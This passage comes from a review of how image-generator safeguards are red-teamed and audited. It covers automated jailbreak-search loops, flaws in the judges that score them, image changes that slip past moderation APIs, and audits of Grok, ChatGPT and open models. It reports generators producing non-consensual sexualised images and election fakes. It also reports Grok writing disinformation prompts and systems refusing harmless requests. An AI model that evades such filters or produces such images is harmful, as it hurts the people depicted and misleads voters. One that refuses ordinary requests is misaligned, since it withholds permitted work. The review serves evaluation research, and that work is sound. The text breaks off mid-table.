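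Single tokens therefore still have considerable influence in these generators, as the word-piece explanation requires. But the images improved when Spingarn and colleagues kept each word's tokens together by averaging only over sentences that contained the whole word. The share of images that were at least as good then rose above 50% for most models and sets of prompts. Keeping the tokens together matters because the text encoder has learned to combine the same tokens into different meanings, as in "housework" and "workhouse", which both consist of "house" and "work".

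No one taught the image generator how to combine the pieces of "farpapmaripterling". It might merge them into something like a butterfly or into something unrelated to any of them, and the experiment can't show which. Spingarn and colleagues left misspellings and rare words out of one set of test prompts because the models often failed on these even with normal embeddings. A generator that cannot draw a misspelled word may do no better with an invented one, but this is a guess, because no one has tested made-up words on these models.

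Systems that rewrite prompts add another unknown. The chat model that does the rewriting might recognise the butterfly in "farpapmaripterling" and replace the word with a plain English description. The generator would then never receive the original word, and a text filter placed after the rewriting could check the description. The chat model might instead treat the word as somebody's name or ask what it means. Millière and Fraser did not test such a system. A study of one would have to record the rewritten prompt as well as the picture, which OpenAI's current API allows.

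## Automated red-teaming and the measurement of its success

Researchers can also use a program to search for prompts that get a prohibited image past a system's defences, without knowing what those defences are. This automated red-teaming yields thousands of images, too many for people to review comfortably, so researchers usually use another program to classify which attempts succeeded. The published success rates depend heavily on how that program classifies the images.

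### How the search works

The experiment is a loop:

1. An attacking program, usually a language model, proposes a prompt.
2. The target, which is the image generator under test, refuses the prompt or returns an image.
3. A judge scores the image by how clearly it breaks a stated rule.
4. The attacking program uses the score, or the refusal, to choose its next prompt.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing a prohibited image.

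Methods differ mainly in what the program changes between attempts. SneakyPrompt and similar methods alter one prompt at a time. RPG-RT, introduced in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025), trains a language model on the results so that it writes better prompts. DREAM and JANUS adjust a whole collection of prompts together. RISE, by Kharlapenko and colleagues, revises general instructions that a language model uses to write many prompts. ART (2024) looks for harmless prompts that still produce unsafe images, since ordinary users could stumble on such prompts.

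The judge guides the search and determines the final result, so its mistakes affect both. A program that searches for high scores will find whatever images receive them, including harmless ones that the judge misclassifies as harmful.

### The rates that earlier studies reported

In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that a method called FGPI succeeded in 120 of 140 runs (85.71%) on DALL·E 3. They made 20 runs in each of seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, and allowed up to three rounds of revision per run.

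An image counted as unsafe if any one of five detectors flagged it, including Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety filter. If each detector wrongly flagged 10% of harmless images and their errors were independent, the five together would flag 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of harmless images.

Kharlapenko and colleagues later ran their version of this ensemble on 433 DALL·E 3 images from searches for hate, suicide, self-injury and graphic violence. People had labelled 88 of the images, or 20%, as explicit violations. Of the images the ensemble flagged, 24% were violations, so a flagged image was only slightly more likely to be a violation than one picked at random.

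In two rows of the FGPI paper's results for Stable Diffusion, the number of successes from harmless prompts exceeds the total number of successes (428 against 424, and 185 against 181), so at least one column must be wrong.

Cao and colleagues reported a 31.33% success rate for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3. They generated 30 images for each of ten prompts about nudity and used NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, to check the images. The rate corresponds to 94 of 300 images. With so few prompts, a single prompt could account for up to ten percentage points of the rate.

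The 86% and the 31% are both called success rates and have the same target, but one is a share of runs across seven categories and the other is a share of images in one category. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this kind of mismatch to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They argue that success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and are measured accurately.

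### Checking the judges against people

To test the accuracy of common judges, Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 generated images. Annotators marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the last counted as a violation. The researchers then calculated each judge's precision (the share of flagged images that were violations) and recall (the share of violations it flagged).

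The table gives precision and then recall for images from searches for nudity. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general-purpose Google model that can interpret images, and the researchers gave it detailed written criteria. InternVL2 is a similar open model. CLIP-NSFW and NudeNet are specialised detectors.

| Judge | Leonardo.ai | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
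| InternVL2 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.95 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| NudeNet | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.05 |

The older detectors did fairly well on Leonardo.ai, where violations were common, and much worse on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2. A likely reason is that these three services already block the obvious violations, and the subtle ones that get through are also the ones simple detectors tend to miss.

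The paper's introduction gives NudeNet's recall on such systems as 4–8%, with high precision, but in the table recall reaches 24% on GPT-Image-2 and precision is only 0.17 on Nano Banana 2.

Suppose that a judge flags 20 of 100 images. The number of violations is

violations = flagged images × precision / recall

If both judges reported a success rate of 20% for DALL·E 3, the corrected rate would be about 19% using Gemini's figures (20 × 0.67 / 0.70) and about 9% using InternVL2's (20 × 0.35 / 0.79). Gemini's reported rate would be nearly right only because its false alarms and misses almost cancel out.

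NudeNet's figures imply about 168 violations in 100 images, which is impossible. If a judge that catches 8% of violations flags 20 of 100 images, many of those flags must be false alarms, so its precision must be far below 0.67. A judge's precision and recall depend on the images it is tested on, and precision falls when violations are rarer, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's image classifier.

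In the DALL·E 3 set, 53 of the 189 images (28%) were violations. Gemini's figures imply that it caught 37 of those 53 and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 136, a false-alarm rate of 13%. If only 30 of 1,000 images were violations and Gemini's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would catch 21 violations and wrongly flag about 128 harmless images. Its precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.14, and the measured success rate would be about 15% when the true rate was 3%.

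The real decline would probably be smaller, because Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included extra images with high Gemini scores, which makes false alarms more common in the set than in ordinary output. The same choice probably inflates Gemini's recall, because violations that Gemini scored low were less likely to be in the set.

The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff for a violation. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.7 or more as a violation. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 images, that cutoff gave a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.77. Raising it to 0.8 increased precision to 1.00 but reduced recall to 0.09.

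### How often people agreed

These figures treat human labels as the truth, although the annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa measures the agreement among several annotators beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of images and chance alone would give 50%, kappa would be 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. For nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues found values from 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the target. On the 433 DALL·E 3 images from other categories, kappa was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

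When people disagree this much, a judge's apparent errors are partly disagreements about the rule. A red liquid, for example, may or may not count as blood, depending on what else is in the picture. The annotators also had very little guidance and no detailed rubric or examples, while Gemini worked from detailed criteria. Some mismatches may therefore come from different rules, and clearer instructions for the annotators would have helped to distinguish these mismatches from real mistakes.

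### Counting prompts or images

A success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Cao and colleagues tested SneakyPrompt against Stable Diffusion's own safety filter with 95 prompts and 30 images per prompt. NudeNet classified 14.39% of the images as successes, but 84.21% of the prompts produced at least one success.

Both figures come from the same experiment. The first, 14.39%, is the chance that a single attempt works, and the second is the chance that at least one of 30 attempts with the same prompt works. If every image had an independent 14.39% chance, about 99% of prompts would have succeeded at least once. The actual figure is lower because successes were concentrated among certain prompts.

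Counting by prompt also magnifies a judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, again with independent errors. A prompt that never produces anything prohibited would still count as a success 6% of the time with three images and 45% of the time with 30. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the same problem for attacks on text models, where one positive verdict among many sampled responses is poor evidence that any of them was a real success.

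### What happened when the earlier methods were rescored

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 again, generating 30 images for each of 33 prompts. NudeNet counted 17 of the 33 prompts (52%) as successes. Gemini found only three violations among the 990 images in the same run (0.3%).

The drop from 52% to 0.3% is exaggerated because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts images. The three images Gemini flagged came from between one and three prompts, so its share of prompts is between 3% and 9%. The drop is still large, and a change in DALL·E 3 cannot explain it because both judges scored the same run. If one flagged image was enough for a prompt to count as a success, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per image could have produced NudeNet's 17 successes.

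This does not prove the 94 successes in the original study were false. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not have those images, and the original ten prompts were not public, so they drew a larger set from the prompts that Cao and colleagues had released. OpenAI may also have changed DALL·E 3's filters between the two studies.

Some of the other failures occurred because DALL·E 3 was much harder to get past than open models, not because of judge error. The researchers reproduced SneakyPrompt and two similar methods, PGJ and MACPrompt, and got success rates of 92% to 100% on open models, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero according to both their own judges and people.

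The evidence about FGPI is less direct. Xu and colleagues link to their code, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found nothing usable there and wrote their own version from the paper's description. They tested it for nudity on a local system that combined an open-weight FLUX.2 model with OpenAI's moderation classifier. The kind of judge FGPI uses counted 55 of 75 prompts as successes (73%), while Gemini counted five (6.7%). Kharlapenko and colleagues did not re-test FGPI on DALL·E 3, where its reported success rate was 85.71% across seven categories.

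On the local system, the researchers could also change only the filter's threshold. Training their version of FGPI with a better judge, Gemini, raised its success rate from 2.9% to 8.3% of images under a lenient threshold. The same trained model produced no successes under a strict threshold. Starting the training under the strict threshold did not help either, because 1,550 attempts yielded only three successful images to learn from.

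### The success rates of RISE

RISE depends less on luck at the start because it tries each set of instructions on many prompts and keeps a set if even a few of the results score well. For the main nudity tests, it first used 2,500 requests to each target to revise its instructions. It then used another 1,500 with the five best sets, with three images per prompt. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three images did.

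| Target | Prompts counted by Gemini | Prompts confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 5.06% | 3.27% |

People confirmed only 55% of the prompts that Gemini labelled successful on DALL·E 3, and 44% in the earlier stage, although Gemini's precision in the calibration set was 0.67. The first two figures are shares of prompts and the third is a share of images, so they need not match exactly. But the lower confirmation rates would be expected if the program had learned to exploit some of Gemini's mistakes. Human review removes Gemini's false positives from the final figure. It probably does not add the violations Gemini missed, because Gemini selected the candidates, so the confirmed success rates may be somewhat low.

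At three images per prompt, 1,500 requests correspond to about 500 prompts, which would give the DALL·E 3 result a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not give an interval, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the prompts came from five sets of instructions.

RISE's 13.33% is a success rate per prompt, with three images for each prompt, so it must be converted to a rate per image before it can be compared with RPG-RT's. The rate per image would be 4.4% if every successful prompt had exactly one prohibited image, and 13.33% if all three were prohibited. Even the lower figure is more than 14 times RPG-RT's 0.3%, and about 2.6 times the 1.7% that RPG-RT achieved when the researchers trained it with Gemini as the judge. RISE therefore still leads per image, but by less than "13% against near zero" suggests. The search budgets also differed, since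 the 0.3% came from a run of 990 requests, while RISE had already used 2,500 before the stage that produced 13.33%.

For most of the other categories, Gemini flagged too many images for people to review them all. The researchers instead multiplied Gemini's success rate by its precision on a labelled sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, that gave

54.9% × 0.38 = 20.9%

This adjustment removes an estimated share of false alarms but does not account for missed violations. It also applies a precision measured per image to a rate measured per prompt. If a prompt has two or three flagged images, the chance that at least one is a real violation is higher than the per-image precision.

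Some of the labelled samples were small. The adjusted rate for hate on GPT-Image-2 was 31.0%, based on one annotator's labels for 30 flagged images. The annotator confirmed 18, so the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the adjusted rate anywhere from 22% to 39%. Even 22% is far above the 3.27% for nudity, but hate is also the category on which people agreed least.

### How far to trust the new measurements

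The annotators belonged to the research team, which also wrote the criteria and built one of the competing methods. The team's employer, White Circle, sells automated red-teaming and guardrails, as its page *Control AI Safety* shows. It benefits from a finding that older tools fail and commercial generators still let prohibited images through. White Circle also has ties to the makers of the systems it tested, because its investors include people who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech.eu's *White Circle lands $11M to help companies secure AI systems* (2026).

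These problems make an outside check of the labels more valuable, though they don't show that the labels are wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release their code and the judge's criteria for three categories, but not the successful prompts or the unsafe images. Other researchers could therefore repeat the search but not check the original labels. They also cannot repeat the DALL·E 3 tests, because OpenAI had removed the model from its API four months before the study appeared.

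The study includes one check on its choice of judge, Gemini. Six other commercial or open models agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of 582 labelled images. Several others were unusable. GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 of the images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. A safety-trained model may therefore be a poor judge of the images that matter most.

Work by other groups supports the claim that judges disagree, though not the figures for DALL·E 3. In *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), five doctoral students labelled 1,000 images for each safeguard under test, without knowing which safeguard had produced them. For one safeguard, they classed 44.1% of the images as unsafe, while NudeNet flagged 29.7% and Google's ShieldGemma 2 flagged 43.1%. For a second, the students classed 15.3% as unsafe and NudeNet flagged 16.9%. All the judges found fewer unsafe images with the second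 safeguard than with the first, but the reduction was 43% by NudeNet's count and 65% by the students'.

An inaccurate judge can still rank methods correctly if it makes similar errors on all of them. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images to manipulate chat models, tested this. A person relabelled 250 responses and agreed with the automated judge on 80% of them. Correcting for the disagreements changed the success rates by up to 7.2 percentage points but did not change the study's main rankings.

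Changing the judge can change how models rank. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same responses from two text models under the same attack. A human annotator found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily explain. One automated judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation service put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The automated judge had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews by Llama-3, while the moderation service had flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

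Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers on text models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many used the rule that came with a borrowed dataset or judge. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state the rule, check the judge against a small labelled sample, and report the exact model and cutoff. They also suggest using more than one judge for comparisons.

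Some studies of image generators have begun to report success using more than one judge or counting method. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives separate success rates for several judges, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts attempts in more than one way. The second paper's evaluation still relies on two older detectors, NudeNet and Q16. Q16 caught 9% of the human-labelled nudity violations on Nano Banana 2.

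Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, as are the rates from OpenAI's own tests. Journalists, institutes and volunteers have tested deployed generators with their own prompts.

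## Audits of what deployed generators let through

Auditors send requests to a publicly available service and record the results. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, audited six image generators in spring 2026 and repeated the test in October, a few weeks before the US midterm elections.

### Fake election images

Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described its method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers started from familiar false claims about American elections, such as mass voter fraud and rigged voting machines. They asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence for these claims. Most of the chatbots refused, but xAI's Grok wrote the prompts. The researchers then tried the prompts on image generators and other media tools, and every tool produced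 some deceptive material, much of it convincing.

The October results were mixed. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring but now consistently answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), Gemini's images had also become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark, and the other generators had changed little.

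*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) has a stronger title than its examples support. Removing a watermark makes a fake more useful but doesn't make Gemini more willing to draw one. Meta AI refused a prompt in April and complied in October, but such systems can answer the same prompt differently on different days. If Meta AI had a 50% chance of refusing in both months, this pattern would occur 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Ten refusals in April followed by ten images in October would be far better evidence, because an unchanged system with those odds would produce that pattern only about once in a million tries. The evidence about ChatGPT is better because ChatGPT gave the same kind of answer to many prompts.

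A better generator can also make an unchanged filter look weaker. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares diffusion models with five newer models that handle both text and images. The researchers switched off all external filters, used five sets of prompts and collected 82,880 images. The newer models tended to produce more unsafe images, partly because the diffusion models often misunderstood abstract prompts and produced corrupted images instead. Gemini's more realistic election pictures may have a similar cause.

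Outsiders also cannot tell which component produced ChatGPT's cartoons. A language model may have rewritten the prompts, as DALL·E 3's did, or OpenAI may have trained the generator to avoid realism on this subject. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a mark labeling it fictional, while the faster version agreed to remove the mark. If both versions used the same image generator and filters, the difference must have come from the chat model, but only OpenAI knows whether they did. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

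An auditor's rule may be stricter than the company's, so some failures in an audit are not failures of the filter. Grok told the researchers that election disinformation was not on its list of prohibited activities. A chatbot can be wrong about its own rules, but Norden said the answer seemed to fit xAI's published instructions for Grok. Companies' policies on public figures also vary. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators for pictures of 15 well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes uneven restrictions, with some platforms allowing almost anything.

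The choice of prompts can also change the results for a single company. In the same month that the Brennan Center found an improvement at OpenAI, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, tested OpenAI's new image generator with false claims about midterm candidates. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the generator produced images spreading the claims in 80% of cases. Both results can be right, since OpenAI may have tightened its rules on ballots and voting but not on candidates, and the two groups may have tested different versions of the generator.

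An older audit had a clearer rule for counting failures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about the 2024 US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* reports that an image counted as a failure if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors. The generators failed in 41% of the 160 tests (95% confidence interval about 34% to 49%). The interval accounts for chance variation in a sample of this size, but not for the researchers' choice of prompts, some of which they worded to get around restrictions.

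The group tested Midjourney again after the company adopted a policy against election disinformation. *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reports that Midjourney still generated misleading pictures of American and European politicians. Repeating a test can show that a new policy has not stopped the failures, even if outsiders don't know how the company tried to enforce it.

### Open models in circulation

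If a hosted service refuses a request, the user can look for an open model instead. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counts the models that developers advertise for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. It covers eight sites, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and models from October 2022 to May 2026.

The researchers combined the written rules of seven of the sites into ten categories, such as sexual content, violence and deepfakes of real people. They then searched the sites with 99 keywords and found 42,906 candidate models. Using each model's title, tags, description and sample images, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 28,948 as generating images from text, and 23,947 of those as advertised by their developers for a prohibited or restricted use. The most popular of these had more than 19 million downloads, and 12 had more than a million each.

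About 76% of the 23,947 models were for sexual or nude content, 38% for material that infringes intellectual property, 4% for violence and 4% for likenesses of real people. A category for minors in sexual contexts included 1,105 models (4.6%). A model could belong to several categories.

The total depends on a broad definition of harm. Wang and colleagues included anything that at least one of the seven sites prohibited or restricted, so a model for legal adult pornography counts even if hosted on a site that allows it. They also counted every version of a model, and every copy on another site, separately. Of the image generators they found, 83% were advertised for prohibited uses, but this share can't be generalized to all open models because they searched specifically for such uses.

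The findings about copies depend less on the definition. Other sites had mirrored 41% of the models, and 12% were still available through an archive after the original site had banned them. When Civitai tightened its policy in April 2025, many models appeared on the archive the next day, so an audit of Civitai alone would have wrongly counted the removals as a success.

A model can be safer or less safe than its description suggests. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, tested more than 200 models from Hugging Face with three known attacks. They found that automated detectors alone substantially overstated the risk, because some of the images the detectors flagged didn't match the request or were badly distorted. Under a stricter measure, which required an image to match the request's meaning and look plausible, many models remained somewhat safe even without a separate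 filter. Others were high-risk, including some with harmless-looking descriptions, and the researchers reported these to Hugging Face.

Many people use open models through other people's websites, whose authors decide whether to include a filter. Hugging Face hosts such sites as "Spaces", small programs that anyone can run in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) took up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on June 25, 2026. They had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed evidence of a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or an uploaded picture. The output checks were typically Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter, which Rando and colleagues had shown to miss violence and some explicit images.

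Reading the code showed whether a Space's developer had installed a filter, which prompting alone could not have settled. But the reading covered only the Space's own code, and a model's training can also make it refuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore asked nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces, once each, to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven complied. One plain request per model is a small test, but it shows that these seven could do it without an elaborate attack.

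### Ready-made image filters

A developer without a filter can send each picture to a commercial moderation service. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three services (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch) with about 600,000 queries. They made simple changes to pictures, such as altering colours, blurring or adding noise, without using any knowledge of how the services worked.

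Their main comparison used 1,000 pornographic images. The researchers sent each original first and kept only the images that a service had flagged. They then altered these and counted a failure whenever the service changed its verdict from unsafe to safe:

failure rate = flagged images that pass after the change / all flagged images

This definition removed the need for a separate judge, because each service's second verdict was compared with its first. The table shows results for the most effective of three fixed colour changes and for one change of adjustable strength.

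| Service | Originals flagged | Passed after colour change | Passed after adjustable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 43.97% | 45.53% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 6.29% | 31.68% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 8.11% | 30.37% |

Amazon's failure rate of 43.97% is 423 of 962 images. The rate excludes images that a service had already missed before the colour change. OpenAI's service had missed the most, 88 of the 1,000. If it still missed all 88 after the change, then with the 74 it newly missed, it would have passed 162 altered images, or about 16%.

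An adjustable change would defeat any filter if it were strong enough to destroy the picture. The researchers therefore scored how similar each altered image was in structure to the original, with 1 meaning identical. For the table, they accepted only altered versions that scored at least 0.6. Without this limit, OpenAI's service eventually passed at least 99% of the flagged images under two of the four adjustable changes, but some of those images may have been unrecognisable by then.

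The ranking of the services is less certain than the fact that all three failed, because only OpenAI's service returns a yes or no. For the other two, the researchers had to choose what counted as unsafe. They counted any warning label from Amazon and a rating of "likely" or "very likely" from Google. A different cutoff for Google would have changed both the set of flagged images and the failure rate.

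Only OpenAI's service was tested on other kinds of content. It was least stable on images of self-harm, followed by sexual content and then violence. On a collection covering all three, the most effective colour change reversed 34.66% of its verdicts, about four times the rate for the pornographic images. Testing only pornography would have greatly overstated the service's robustness.

These results apply most directly to websites where people upload pictures, because a generator's own filter normally checks a picture before the user can alter it. OpenAI might also use a different classifier in ChatGPT from the one it offers developers, the same uncertainty Villa and colleagues faced with DALL·E.

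### Reports, repairs and repeat failures at OpenAI

The British security company Mindgard tested ChatGPT and found on January 1, 2026 that users could get around OpenAI's safeguards and produce sexualised images of fictitious and real people. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company told OpenAI on January 28 and published the finding on February 19.

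In June the BBC reported that ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, had produced scenes of graphic violence and sexualised images for Mindgard's researchers that spring. All the people shown were AI-generated adults. The BBC looked at some of the images but did not publish the prompt.

Mindgard's researchers had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. They believed OpenAI had then tried to block the prompt, but they found the block easy to get around. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against that type of prompt. The researchers replied that small further changes still produced disturbing pictures. OpenAI also said it had fixed an earlier problem with nude images of real people, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made by another method.

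Mindgard sells security testing, so it gains from publicity about failures, and neither report gives the number of attempts. These drawbacks matter little to the claim that the failures were possible, since a single genuine image proves that. Judging OpenAI's repairs, however, requires the number of attempts. If the original prompt had worked nine times in ten and the altered one worked once in 200, the repairs would have accomplished a lot, but a reporter who saw one new image could not have known that.

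The repairs also show a problem with repeating an audit. A company that knows the test prompts can block them without fixing the underlying weakness. An auditor who repeats the same test will then record an improvement that most users would never notice. Adding new prompts on the same subject avoids this but makes the two rounds harder to compare.

### Grok after the new restrictions

In late December 2025, people were using Grok on the social network X to alter photographs to show the subjects in revealing clothes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis, reported by Bloomberg, that counted as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period. X first limited image editing to paying users and later blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing.

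Nine Reuters journalists then tested whether the restrictions worked. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3, reports that Grok still made sexualised images even when the journalists warned it that the subject did not consent. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok did so for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the journalists had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

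The lower rate in the second round may not reflect any change to Grok. The rate fell by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 32-point decrease to a 3-point increase, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The rounds also used different numbers of prompts, so the second was not an exact repeat of the first.

Competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts and warned the journalists about making images of people without their consent. The failure therefore did not come from a general inability of chatbots to recognise the problem.

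The test also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the earlier flood of sexualised images, while the chatbot still complied, according to the Reuters text in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The company may have put a new filter on the account but not on the chatbot, changed the account's instructions, or switched off some of its image features. X and xAI did not answer the journalists' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

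### Harmful images from harmless-looking requests

Mindgard and Reuters looked for particular failures. Other harmful images come from prompts that nobody would think to block, because only the picture is harmful. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Inel and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to look for such prompts, try them on several current image generators through a simple website, and mark what was harmful about the results. The first round yielded more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and images with machine-made safety labels, and people described the harm in detail for about 1,500 of them.

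Volunteers can catch harms that the judge in an automated search would miss, such as a picture that degrades a particular group in a way no classifier has a category for. Quaye and colleagues recruited from diverse populations for that reason. The automated search in *ART* also found some of these cases on several generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

The size of the Nibbler collection is a poor measure of how often the generators failed. The volunteers were trying to cause failures, and 10,000 examples could come from 20,000 attempts or from a million.

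Researchers can avoid some of this selection by running whole collections of existing prompts. In *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), Qu, Shen and colleagues sorted unsafe images into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. They ran four collections of prompts through Stable Diffusion, the earlier Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and a demo version of DALL·E 2. According to a Chinese-language summary of the paper, 14.56% of all the images were unsafe, and Stable Diffusion was especially prone to producing them.

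Even this is not the rate that an ordinary user would experience, because it depends on the mixture of prompts. Suppose that a generator produces an unsafe image for 40% of hostile prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 20% of the images would be unsafe. If only one user request in a thousand were hostile, the rate would be

0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.14%

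The generator and its filters are the same in both cases. Most of the unsafe images in the second case would come from ordinary prompts, the kind of failure that Nibbler's volunteers looked for. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, even a failure rate of one in a million would produce 4,000 unsafe images every week.

To work out the real rate, an auditor would need to know what people ask for, but normally only companies can see this, in their logs. To observe requests on a small scale, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, recorded what people typed for a week, and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, a Google model, classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

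Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. Of these, 83% asked the program to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53 requests) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people, so most targets were not celebrities. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces, because they had not advertised theirs for sexual content. It could also be too high. Someone who got an error might reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count separately. People whom ChatGPT or Gemini had refused may also have been more likely to try an unfamiliar Space than people who wanted a background removed, which the large services allow. The figure covers requests to a few unknown Spaces in one week, and the mix at OpenAI or Google could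 be very different.

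## Wrongful blocking, political blocking and silent prompt rewriting

A generator that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test for harmful images. Such a test also can't detect a system that blocks images of one country's politicians but not another's, or one that changes a prompt and draws something the user didn't ask for. To find these failures, researchers send harmless prompts and compare the results.

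### Refusing harmless requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused one of them, a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

For seven of the nine categories, the researchers started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image prompts. The existing questions about violence were too mild and those about discrimination too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts for these two categories. Gemini then removed any prompt it classified as harmful, and people checked a sample of 100 per category. More than 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed were harmless.

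Finally, the researchers ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon, an open model from Meta, and kept only prompts that it often refused. The benchmark therefore measures how systems handle borderline wording, and its refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience. This step may also have increased the share of mislabelled prompts, because Chameleon was probably more likely to refuse the few that were harmful.

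The main test used 200 prompts per category, or 100 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage that each system refused.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 (API) | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 |
| Privacy of organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 |
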